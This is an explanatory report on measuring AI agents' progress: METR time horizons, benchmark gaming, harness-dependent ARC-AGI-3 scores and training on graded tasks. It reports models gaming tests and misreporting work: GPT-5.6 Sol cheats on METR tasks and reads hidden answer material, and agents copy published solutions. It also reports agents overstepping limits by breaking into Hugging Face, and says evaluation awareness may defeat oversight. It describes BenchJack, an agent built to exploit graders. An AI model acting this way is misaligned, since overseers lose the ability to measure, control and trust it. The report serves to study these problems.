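| Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 14 doublings | Date reached |
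|---|---|---|
| 10% shorter | 31 months | September 2028 |
| The same length | 56 months | October 2030 |
| 10% longer | 112 months | June 2035 |

If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months. The measurements so far can't rule out any of these rows, because a 10% difference between successive doublings is small compared with the uncertainty about each model's horizon.

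*METR Time Horizons*, a post about METR's January 2026 revision, calculates that horizons are growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and takes this to suggest a median estimate of three years until AGI. It also predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. METR's November estimate was still tenfold a year, so growth had not slowed by then.

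These forecasts start from the same data, so they do not independently confirm each other. The forecasts also influence work at METR. Its *Progress Report* (2026) mentions that one of METR's researchers has published a simplified version of the AI Futures model.

### METR's answers to common misreadings

Kwa thinks the caveats get lost in the publicity. He wrote his list of misunderstandings because he often saw people overstate the precision of the measurements and draw conclusions that the evidence doesn't fully support. METR's website addresses several of them.

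Joe Weisenthal, the other host of Odd Lots, said that when he first saw a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Opus 4.6, he assumed the model could work alone for that long and return with an answer. METR says the number measures how difficult a task is, not how long the agent works on it. Sequoia mixes up the two in its essay. Its main example is an agent that runs for 31 minutes to find a job candidate. Sequoia later tells founders that their agents can probably "work reliably for ~30 minutes", which seems to be the time a person would need for the same work.

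Many readers also take the graph to cover every kind of work. Todd, in a newsletter, says current AI is very bad at ill-defined work that depends on context and coordination, but infers from the time horizon that this is about to change. METR doesn't think that even an eight-hour horizon would let AI automate all jobs, because most jobs involve other people and results that a program can't score. Kwa estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in a real kitchen.

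A better version of the argument starts from METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which extended the method beyond software and showed similar exponential trends from different starting points. METR found that the horizon for visual computer use is 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, which puts it 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind. At four months per doubling, it would reach software's current level in about two years. This assumes that progress elsewhere keeps up with progress in software, which Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, gives a reason to doubt. AI has improved fastest where a program can check whether an attempt worked, and coding has unusually good feedback of this kind. Wiblin also withdraws a claim from earlier episodes of his podcast, that the graph is strong evidence AI will soon take over AI research. Coding is only part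 of that research, and people at AI companies spend less time on it as AI automates it.

Whether a 50% success rate is enough to delegate a task depends on how long the result takes to check. Suppose a job takes a person ten hours and checking an agent's attempt takes two. Delegating takes two hours if the agent succeeds and twelve if it fails and the person has to do the job, or seven on average, which saves three hours. If checking takes six hours, the average is eleven and delegating loses an hour. If nobody checks, half the results are wrong. Joel Becker, a METR researcher, told Odd Lots that checking can be slow because the reviewer didn't write the solution and has to learn how it works. Retrying helps less than one might expect, because agents tend to fail the same tasks repeatedly.

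Becker defended the 50% figure by saying that METR can measure it more accurately and that the 80% horizon grows at about the same rate. He said the 80% horizon is about five times shorter, which puts it roughly eight to nine months behind if horizons double every four months. Even an 80% success rate is well below the 98% that Kwa thinks some jobs need.

### Does any company aim at the graph?

The New York Times column claims that OpenAI and Anthropic "have fought to outdo one another's time-horizon scores", but it doesn't cite a document or an employee. By the definition used so far, the horizon is a target only if someone at a company has tried to raise it, for example by choosing training tasks to match METR's.

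In December 2025, when METR published its first result for Opus 4.5, a critic explained how a company could raise its model's measured horizon. The best models' horizons had risen from about one hour to over four during 2025, but METR's original collection had only 14 tasks in that range. METR had publicly described the topic of each task in the larger set from which it drew most of them, and most in that range were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning jobs. A company could generate similar problems, or buy them from a data supplier, and train on them. The critic did not accuse anyone of trying to raise the horizon, and thought companies probably had other reasons to train these skills. He argued that METR measures what the companies are already working on.

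He also suspected that the choice of skills could lower a score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours and none of those that take two to four. The longer group had only six tasks, most of them cybersecurity puzzles. Anthropic may have avoided training on such skills because they are dangerous. If so, the model's horizon of about an hour was partly the result of a safety decision. Six tasks are too few to test this guess.

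The effect of a few extra successes is easy to exaggerate. The range from one to four hours spans two doublings, with about seven tasks in each. If the tasks are evenly spread and count equally, passing one more moves the whole curve by about a seventh of a doubling, or 10%. A company would need around 14 more successes to go from one hour to four. Training on a handful of tasks like those in the test could therefore change the ranking of two close rivals but could hardly produce the trend. The effect is larger where tasks are scarce, as METR found when it left out the public tasks and the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%.

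METR's larger collection did not solve the shortage. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique from April 2026, notes that 82 of the 228 tasks take people less than four minutes. Opus 4.6 solves 98% of those, so they barely help to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to half. A METR employee agreed that the collection could not accurately measure Opus 4.6, and added that long tasks are hard to make even with enough money. METR had developed one new set with Epoch AI, but models were already solving part of it before it was finished.

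The main reply to the gaming argument is that most of METR's tasks are private. To keep them from leaking, METR tests open-source models only through providers that agree not to keep any data. Anthropic also told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. Becker thinks Chinese models lag further behind on time horizons than on ordinary benchmarks, but does not claim to have measured this. If they do, the time horizon may be harder to game than a public test. Tuning the harness also seems to help little. METR found that Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, the companies' own coding harnesses, had no significant advantage over its standard ones.

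Keeping tasks private doesn't stop a company from training on similar ones. To avoid overestimating real-world performance, METR would have to make its tasks more realistic than the companies' training environments, and Kwa considers this hard.

There is no direct evidence that a company has chosen training tasks, or delayed or released a model, to improve its time horizon. There is much stronger evidence that companies aim to improve the coding skill it measures. Wiblin lists three reasons for their focus on coding: training works well there, programmers are expensive, and better coding helps the companies automate their own research. All three would apply without METR's graph. Painter says METR chose software partly because the industry was already concentrating on it, so METR expected any dangerous autonomy to appear there first.

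Becker suspects that METR's tasks are becoming a narrower slice of all possible work and increasingly resemble what the companies train on. He thinks the progress is real and partly carries over to messier tasks. But if his suspicion is right, some of the recent acceleration comes from companies getting better at the kind of task METR can grade, and the horizon for other work is growing more slowly.

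## Two scores that depended on the scoring rule: GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

Anyone who scores an agent has to decide what counts as a success and which software (the harness) the model may use. In 2026, two OpenAI models got very different scores depending on those decisions. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks, and its time horizon depended on how METR counted the cheating. GPT-6 Astra solved the puzzles in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark legitimately, but its score depended on the harness, and OpenAI advertised the higher of two results.

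### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI gave METR access to Sol before its release, and METR (2026) published a summary of its evaluation on 26 June. METR defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids, instead of solving the task within the expected limits. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same type of harness. In one task, Sol obtained hidden material that revealed the expected answer. METR thinks the wording of the instructions also affects how often a model cheats.

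METR then had to decide how to count these runs. Suppose an agent attempts a 20-hour task ten times. It succeeds honestly twice, fails honestly three times and cheats five times. Its success rate is 20% if cheating counts as failure, 40% if METR excludes the cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. For Sol, these three scoring rules produced three different time horizons.

| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
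|---|---|---|
| As failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, or 4.6 doublings. METR estimated in November that each doubling took 3.6 months, and at that rate the choice of rule makes as much difference as 16 months of progress.

METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement. The 270-hour horizon is nine times as long as the longest task in METR's collection. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, and the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. The 71-hour estimate also relies on the remaining runs being typical. If Sol cheated mainly when it was stuck, it would have failed many of the excluded runs had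 it not cheated, and 71 hours is too high.

The usual rule, which counts cheating runs as failures, gives the most plausible figure, 11.3 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts that roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. But the figure can be too low if Sol could have done some of those tasks honestly, or too high if METR missed some cheating and counted it as success.

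METR therefore relied on other evidence to judge Sol's capabilities. Benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models. METR concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. This safety judgment rested partly on scores from the company whose model METR was evaluating.

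OpenAI also had some control over what METR could publish. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the post. According to METR, both sides understood informally that the review was for confidential material, and METR did not change its conclusions or tone because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. OpenAI approved a post that reported a record rate of cheating, which is some evidence that it did not use the review to block bad news.

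### Why less cheating may not be reassuring

METR found it reassuring that Sol's cheating was easy to see. OpenAI had noticed bad behaviour in its internal use of the model and told METR about it, so OpenAI would probably notice worse behaviour too. METR would worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI then built an evaluation to check whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time and that GPT-6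 Astra never did.

Astra may simply behave better, but a model that recognised the test and behaved well only there would also score 0%. OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's in tests that asked the models to evade monitoring. OpenAI's system card for the next version, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs that the model recognises when it is being evaluated. METR thinks outside evaluators cannot rule out that a model behaves well only when tested by running ordinary pre-release tests, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

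### How many benchmarks an agent could game

A model can cheat on a test only if the test has a weakness. In May 2026 Wang and colleagues, the Berkeley group that described IQuest-Coder-V1's copied fixes, presented an automatic auditor called BenchJack. It is a coding agent instructed to get the highest possible score on a benchmark without doing the tasks. BenchJack studies how the benchmark runs and grades its tasks, looks for eight types of flaw, and then builds a working exploit, which may use only the information and actions available to an ordinary agent during the test.

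Wang and colleagues applied BenchJack to ten popular agent benchmarks and found a working exploit for every one. On nine of them, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench, it got a near-perfect score without solving any tasks. BenchJack found 219 flaws in total. The most damaging were usually weaknesses in the benchmark's overall design, such as poor separation between the agent and the grader, rather than mistakes in individual tasks.

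Repairs worked well only where the original design was sound. A second coding agent patched each benchmark, which stopped almost all the original exploits. But BenchJack found new ones when it audited the patched versions, and only four of the ten repairs cut the share of exploitable tasks by more than half. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained highly exploitable. Wang and colleagues then repeated the attack and repair three times on the four best-designed benchmarks. The share of exploitable tasks fell below 10% on all four and to zero on two, the web-browsing benchmark WebArena and the computer-use benchmark OSWorld. BenchJack could not find another exploit on those two, but a different or stronger attacker might.

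BenchJack shows what an agent could do if it tried to cheat, while the July 2026 audit of 15 benchmarks by Shao and colleagues examined what agents had done. They found that shortcuts had inflated the score in 21.7% of the runs they examined on SWE-bench Verified, 10.8% on SWE-bench Pro and 7.7% on Terminal-Bench. The researchers had selected runs that looked suspicious, so the rates for all runs are probably lower. On these benchmarks, agents seem to have exploited far fewer tasks than BenchJack could. But the audit may have missed some cases, since it caught 29 of the 38 copied answers that human labels identified on another benchmark.

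That benchmark was Frontier Science, a set of scientific problems from OpenAI, and it had the highest rate of shortcuts. Two models, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, made 960 attempts and passed 494. In 331 of the passes they used a shortcut, usually finding the paper behind the question and copying its solution. The pass rate is 51% if these count as successes and 17% if they count as failures. Both models used shortcuts at similar rates, which suggests that the main problem was the benchmark and not one model's habits.

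Shao and colleagues found no inflated scores in five of the sets of runs. Four of those used internal test suites, and several of the researchers work for the Chinese company Tencent, so this is weak evidence that outside benchmarks can also be free of inflated scores. The audit also included errors that no agent had tried to cause. On WildClawBench, for example, the grader gave full marks to an empty submission.

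### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

The dispute over GPT-6 Astra was about the test conditions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop co-founded in 2024, introduced the benchmark in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It consists of small puzzle games without instructions, so the agent has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan its moves. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and the score compares the number of actions a model needs with the number people needed.

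ARC Prize at first gave every model on its official leaderboard the same simple harness. According to The Decoder, the foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who built software around it. Tests with Duke University supported this choice. With a hand-built harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness was designed for and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

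After Sol scored only 7.8%, OpenAI objected that the simple harness handicapped its models. Its paper *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explained that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes, but had to work out the game again each time. Once the record grew too long, Sol also lost the oldest moves. OpenAI changed two settings so that the model kept its reasoning and summarised long histories instead of cutting them off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

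OpenAI also uses these settings in ChatGPT and Codex. According to the technology firm noqta, Chollet accepts general settings available to all of a company's developers, but not a harness made to solve the benchmark. By that rule, OpenAI's settings are allowed.

By September ARC Prize had two versions of the test, which it describes in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features designed by the model's developer, which for Astra means keeping its hidden reasoning and summarising long conversations. ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses on unpublished games, at six levels of reasoning effort.

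| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher on the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none than it did in its best Standard run. Its adapter runs also cost less at every effort level. Small differences within a column mean little because ARC Prize uses a single run instead of an average.

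The Standard harness measures how well a model performs when it must decide for itself what to write down, and it gives every company's model the same conditions. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. The Provider Adapter measures Astra together with OpenAI's memory features, which is closer to what OpenAI's customers use. It is arguably also the fairer comparison with people, who remember what they were thinking between moves. But ARC Prize cannot see the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

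### How OpenAI advertised the result

OpenAI's launch post opens by claiming that Astra "saturates ARC-AGI-3" with a score of 99.9%. Its results table puts this beside 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. In a footnote, OpenAI discloses that its harness changed two settings and says the changes were not aimed at ARC-AGI-3. But Sol's 7.8% came from the Standard harness, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out, so the table compares Astra and Sol under different conditions.

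| Comparison | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| As advertised | 7.8% | 99.9% |
| Standard harness for both | 7.8% | 62.7% |
| OpenAI's memory settings for both | 38.3% (public games) | 99.9% |

The last row is only approximate because Sol and Astra played different sets of games. Astra was still far ahead under either rule, by about 55 points on the Standard harness and about 62 with OpenAI's settings, compared with the advertised gap of 92. The comparison with Opus 5 is also doubtful, since TNW reports that a harness built by the chip company Nvidia took that model from 30.2% to clearing every level. But Nvidia may have tuned its harness to the games, so this doesn't show that Opus 5 is Astra's equal.

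OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch that people might one day look back and think AGI arrived with Astra, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. ARC Prize called the model a step change but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real problems.

News outlets reported the two scores differently. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) led with the lower score on launch day. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared 99.9% with 7.8% without mentioning the harness. Live Science describes the adapter as inaccessible to rival developers, while TNW notes that any developer can use the features it relies on. Both can be right, since anyone who builds on OpenAI's models can turn these features on, but they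 do not work with a competitor's model.

ARC-AGI-3 also meets the definition of a target. OpenAI studied why its model scored badly, changed the harness settings, published the better result and then put the benchmark at the top of its next launch. This does not show that OpenAI trained Astra on similar games. It also does not show that OpenAI tried many settings until one worked, and it used the ones it chose in its products anyway.

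Other figures in the launch post changed after publication. Fortune compared archived copies and found changes to five results, according to TNW. Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often it made things up in one internal test, went from 4.2% to 2% and back. The score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Some edits favoured Anthropic. An earlier draft for journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches its result at maximum effort. The published 99.9% came from a lower effort setting, and OpenAI says in the post that it reports the best score at any effort.

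Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy call this kind of practice "benchmaxxing", meaning re-running a test under different conditions until the score improves. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI gave Fortune a more innocent explanation, that companies are often still changing the model version, harness and grading in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies should say what they changed when they revise a published score.

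## Benchmark-style tasks as training material

OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on ARC-AGI-3 by changing two harness settings, without changing the model. A company can also try to raise a model's score by training it on tasks that work like the benchmark's.

### One round of reinforcement learning

In the earlier calendar repair task, an agent has to fix a mistake with 29 February. To train a model on this task, a company has it make several attempts, say eight, from the same starting files. The model's output is partly random, so the attempts differ. The hidden tests then check each result. If two attempts pass, they each earn a reward of 1, and the other six earn 0.

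The training program compares each reward with the group's average, here 0.25. Each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output:

change in weights ∝ Σ (r − r̄) × ∇ log p

Here r is an attempt's reward, r̄ is the group's average, and p is the probability that the model would produce that attempt. ∇ log p is the direction to move the weights to make the attempt more likely. Summing the updates from all eight attempts makes the steps in the successes a little more likely and the steps in the failures a little less likely. GRPO, a training method that Wang and colleagues contrast with tuning a harness, works this way with some refinements.

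The reward does not show which step made an attempt succeed or fail. But over thousands of tasks, a good habit such as rerunning the program before finishing appears more often in successful attempts, so training strengthens it. Training also strengthens bad habits if they help an attempt pass. An agent that edits the test files earns the same reward as one that repairs the calendar. Faulty tests also distort training. If a test requires a function name that is missing from the task description, as in the Pylint example from SWE-bench Verified, only attempts that guess the name earn a reward.

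If all eight attempts pass, or all eight fail, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. When the chance of success is p, the average squared difference from the mean reward is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a 50% success rate and 0.09 at 90%. Companies therefore need tasks that the model solves some of the time, and these can be hard to find. On METR's tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, for instance, GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third, so it would have learned nothing from the rest in so few attempts.

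### Why any graded task can become a training task

Benchmark tasks and training environments both consist of a starting state, instructions and a grader. In his list of limitations for METR, Kwa writes that "anything automatically gradable can be an RL [reinforcement learning] environment". He adds that companies already train models extensively on rewards from such environments, and cites the DeepSeek-R1 paper as an example.

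A benchmark can therefore overestimate real-world ability even if none of its tasks has leaked. Kwa's argument holds as long as the model has practised work that a program can grade, since every benchmark task is of that kind. So keeping the tasks private is only partial protection, as *How to game the METR plot* pointed out about METR's collection. Kwa also notes that benchmark developers mostly write tasks that models can't do yet but may be able to do in one or two years. Those are roughly the tasks that companies will soon want for training.

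METR, quoted by Witkin, says automatic grading restricts the form an answer can take, which makes tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for "sensible value judgments". Few of METR's tasks require an agent to use a limited resource carefully. A company that trained its model on tasks designed the same way would give it little practice at open-ended work, value judgments or managing limited resources.

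### Who makes the tasks

Companies can write training environments themselves or buy them. One supplier is Mechanize, a San Francisco start-up founded by former staff of Epoch AI, the research group behind several of the measures discussed here. According to a sponsor's notice in a 2026 post by the commentator Hanania, Mechanize was offering software engineers a base salary of $300,000 to $400,000 a year plus bonuses, with no degree or previous coding experience required. For a 2,000-hour working year, this is $150 to $200 an hour, compared with the $50 to $100 an hour that METR paid people to attempt its tasks. These salaries suggest that Mechanize expects customers to pay well for its work, but the notice doesn't include its revenue or customers.

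Other training tasks are free, such as the 19,000 released with SWE-bench in 2023 and similar sets released since. Pull requests, the source of SWE-bench's tasks, are an almost unlimited raw material, but turning them into sound tasks is difficult, as OpenAI's audits showed. Terminal-Bench 2.0 has automatic pass-or-fail checks and an open-source framework, Harbor, for running agents on its tasks. Wang and colleagues used both to tune their harnesses, and a company could train a model on the same kind of tasks.

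Kwa describes writing tasks and timing people on them as "super expensive", and METR has struggled to produce enough long tasks. Suppliers of training environments have less work to do for each task, because a training task needs a grader but nobody has to be timed on it. They can also sell the same task to several companies. Those companies might therefore train their agents on more new long tasks than METR can produce for its measurements, though no public figures show how many they have.

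### Does the practice carry over?

If training on checkable tasks were enough, a large increase in such training should have produced a large jump in measured ability. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought this possible. He saw fairly good arguments that companies would greatly scale up reinforcement learning in 2025, and that progress would be especially fast on easily verified programming tasks. He thought METR's 50% time horizon might then reach eight hours by August of that year.

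METR first measured GPT-5's horizon that month at about 2 hours 17 minutes, almost two doublings short. Greenblatt calculated a doubling time of about 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 in 2024, and saw no very large jumps despite the extra training. This suggests that more practice on graded tasks helped, but much less than he had thought it might. Other changes also affect the horizon, so the figures do not isolate the effect of training. Marcus, for example, credits much of the progress in early 2026 to code interpreters, automatic verification and better harnesses.

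The faster pace may also be temporary, as *METR Time Horizons* predicts. A company can increase reinforcement learning fifty-fold by raising its share of the company's computing power from 1% to 50%, but only once. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the company's total computing power.

In their July 2026 experiment, Wang and colleagues tested directly whether gains carry over to new tasks, although they tuned the harness around GPT-5.5 and did not change the model's weights. In the first round, described earlier, they tuned each harness on one set of Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks and tested it on a wider set. In the second round, each method started from its own tuned harness and got more budget to tune it on the whole wider set.

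| Harness | Wider set after round one | Wider set after round two | New tasks only, after round one (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned baseline | 56.8% | 56.8% | 50% |
| GEPA | 54.5% | 72.7% | 35% |
| Meta Harness | 68.2% | 59.1% | 70% |
| RELAI-VCL | 72.7% | 77.3% | 65% |

The last column estimates how each harness did on the new tasks alone, since the published figure for the wider set also includes the tasks used for tuning. The estimates assume that the sets contained 12 and 22 tasks, as the percentages suggest, and that each harness did equally well on the original tasks both times. Meta Harness appears to have transferred slightly better than RELAI-VCL, the method made by the researchers' own company, but the difference of one run out of 20 means little. GEPA's drop of three runs below the baseline is also small, but it fits with the task-specific lessons in its instructions.

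The second-round scores can't show transfer, because each method had just tuned on those tasks. GEPA gained 18 points while its instructions grew from 103 lines to 195. Meta Harness lost nine points after adding code that shortens long terminal output. Wang and colleagues conclude that gains accumulate only if the method rejects changes that break tasks the agent could already solve, as RELAI-VCL does. This is plausible, but the evidence is one method's results on 22 tasks. The overfitting that IFBench's developers found is more relevant to training weights, but it concerns instruction-following, not long agentic tasks.

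Real work is a harder test. OpenAI estimates how often its agents succeed on research tasks from inside the company. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to each pair of figures, with the middle of each range as the task length, gives a rough time horizon for this work:

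| Horizon on OpenAI's own tasks (estimate) | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubled about every five months, which is fast but slower than the 3.6 months METR found on its own tasks. The 80% horizon barely moved. The 80% estimate is less reliable because it extends the curve to tasks much shorter than those OpenAI reported. But Naam, who adjusted OpenAI's data for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools, also puts the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes, and at about nine minutes for similar data from Google.

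Naam compares these figures with horizons he extrapolated from benchmarks, which were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. He argues that the gap is widening. Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to a task, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for the full factor of ten would leave a gap of about three- to fourfold, which is about two doublings, or seven months at METR's latest pace. The adjustment would not explain why the 80% horizon on OpenAI's work has grown so slowly.

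### Tasks that need judgment

In METR's November 2026 update, Kinniment and colleagues extended the time-horizon series and also tested models on work that no program can grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review's coverage, describes two of these tests. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems. METR's researchers scored the designs, and METR staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

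METR chose such tasks because they matter for automating AI research, which requires deciding what is worth measuring and which arguments are sound. It may take months to find out whether a new research direction was a good choice, so a training program can't reward a model within minutes for choosing well.

In *TASTE*, Anthropic researchers Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) found a similar weakness with a more quantitative test of whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and experienced researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept only the 92 pairs that the researchers felt strongly confident in comparing. They estimate that human researchers would agree with the benchmark's answers on these pairs 77% of the time. Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 agreed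 60% of the time.

Fable 5 scored well below the human level and not far above the 50% that guessing would give. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points. The test also measures agreement with a particular group of researchers, who may share mistaken preferences. Baig and colleagues had no other way to establish a right answer, so they chose pairs on which people agree.

GPT-6.2 Astra may be a commercial example of the same gap. It did well on OpenAI's launch benchmarks but disappointed many early users. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that the model solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants. He finds it most useful when someone sets up the work so that the model needs no wisdom. Training mostly on tasks with precise instructions could explain this, but OpenAI has not published its training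 mix.

### Will judgment catch up?

One reading of this evidence is that agents improve and gain autonomy fastest at work that a program can check, and that companies sell them for that work first. Companies can give a model millions of graded attempts at coding and mathematics, but far fewer at choosing a research direction. Benchmarks reinforce the pattern because they need automatic grading too. Naam describes this as a selection bias towards cut-and-dried tasks and away from messy real work.

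The reply is that judgment improves too, but later. According to Newsroom America, METR rated models' evaluation designs "clearly below the bar" a year ago, while newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". This is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can clear METR's bar without being useful. Two non-numerical human ratings a year apart can't show whether judgment is improving as fast as coding. But they are evidence against the strongest version of the first reading, in which skills without automatic rewards hardly improve at all.

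Agents do not always do better on work that a program can check. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but on 25% of tasks in writing code to run models for users. Tests can check much of that code, while it is less obvious how a program would check whether an agent had monitored a training run well. The difficulty and length of the tasks may matter more here than whether a program can grade them.

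The NanoGPT speedrun, a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible, is another awkward case. A change counts as an improvement if it shortens training time. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR had six AI models try to beat the record from March 2026, with up to $10,000 each per run. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be random noise.

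METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or about $2,500, on each 1% gain, so $10,000 of their work would yield about 4%. That estimate is very uncertain. Volunteers had already cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes, so few easy gains remained. The project's maintainer thought about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle go into the project, but that many were not very original. An automatic check was evidently not enough to make the agents good at this work. People who had worked on the speedrun told METR that they spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so progress depends partly on judging which ideas to try.

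Companies could also turn judgment into something a program can grade. Once researchers have labelled the better of two proposals, a program can reward a model for making the same choice. TASTE is therefore already a possible training environment, though a small one. Expert labels cost far more than running a test, and if people agree with them only 77% of the time, nearly a quarter of the rewards would go to choices that another researcher would dispute. A company could use an AI grader instead, but the grader would also need good judgment, and a model trained against it could learn to give answers the grader scores highly instead of good ones, which Mowshowitz suspects Astra of doing.

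To distinguish a lag from a lasting limit, METR would need to give the same judgment tasks to several generations of models and compare their progress with the time-horizon trend. A lag would produce a similar curve some months or years behind, while a limit would make the curve flatten as the coding one keeps rising. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. In that case, companies will have precise numbers for coding and rough ones for judgment, which gives them a reason to concentrate on coding even if both are improving.

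## OpenAI's roadmap: from five levels to an automated researcher

OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that such a system must be good at many kinds of work and must do that work without a person directing every action. OpenAI has made the second requirement more concrete with a scale of five levels in 2024, two dated goals for automating its own research in 2025, and data on how often its agents succeed at that research in 2026.

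### Five levels

In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI had shown its staff a scale for tracking progress towards AGI. Executives placed the company at the first level and close to the second.

| Level | What the AI can do | What is left to people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | Hold a conversation | Ask each question and act on the answer |
| 2. Reasoners | Solve problems as well as someone with a doctorate but no tools | Pose each problem and apply the solution |
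| 3. Agents | Act on a user's behalf for several days | Set a goal and check the result |
| 4. Innovators | Come up with new ideas and inventions | Choose which ones to pursue |
| 5. Organizations | Do the work of a whole organisation | Decide what the organisation is for |

OpenAI's short descriptions cover only the AI's abilities, so the last column is an inference. People have less to do at each higher level. Someone who uses a chatbot still has to do the job, while the owner of a level-five system would only have to choose its purpose.

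A highly capable system that leaves decisions to its user fits poorly on this scale. Suppose a program proposes excellent drug molecules and a chemist chooses every experiment. The program's ideas would put it at level four, even though the chemist is as involved as any chatbot user. To move up a level, the program would have to take over the chemist's decisions.

Bloomberg described the scale as a work in progress, and its report included no test for deciding when OpenAI had reached a level. There is no public evidence that OpenAI used the levels to choose what to train or release. They are better read as a statement of the company's ambitions than as a measure it was trying to raise.

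### Ability and autonomy on separate scales

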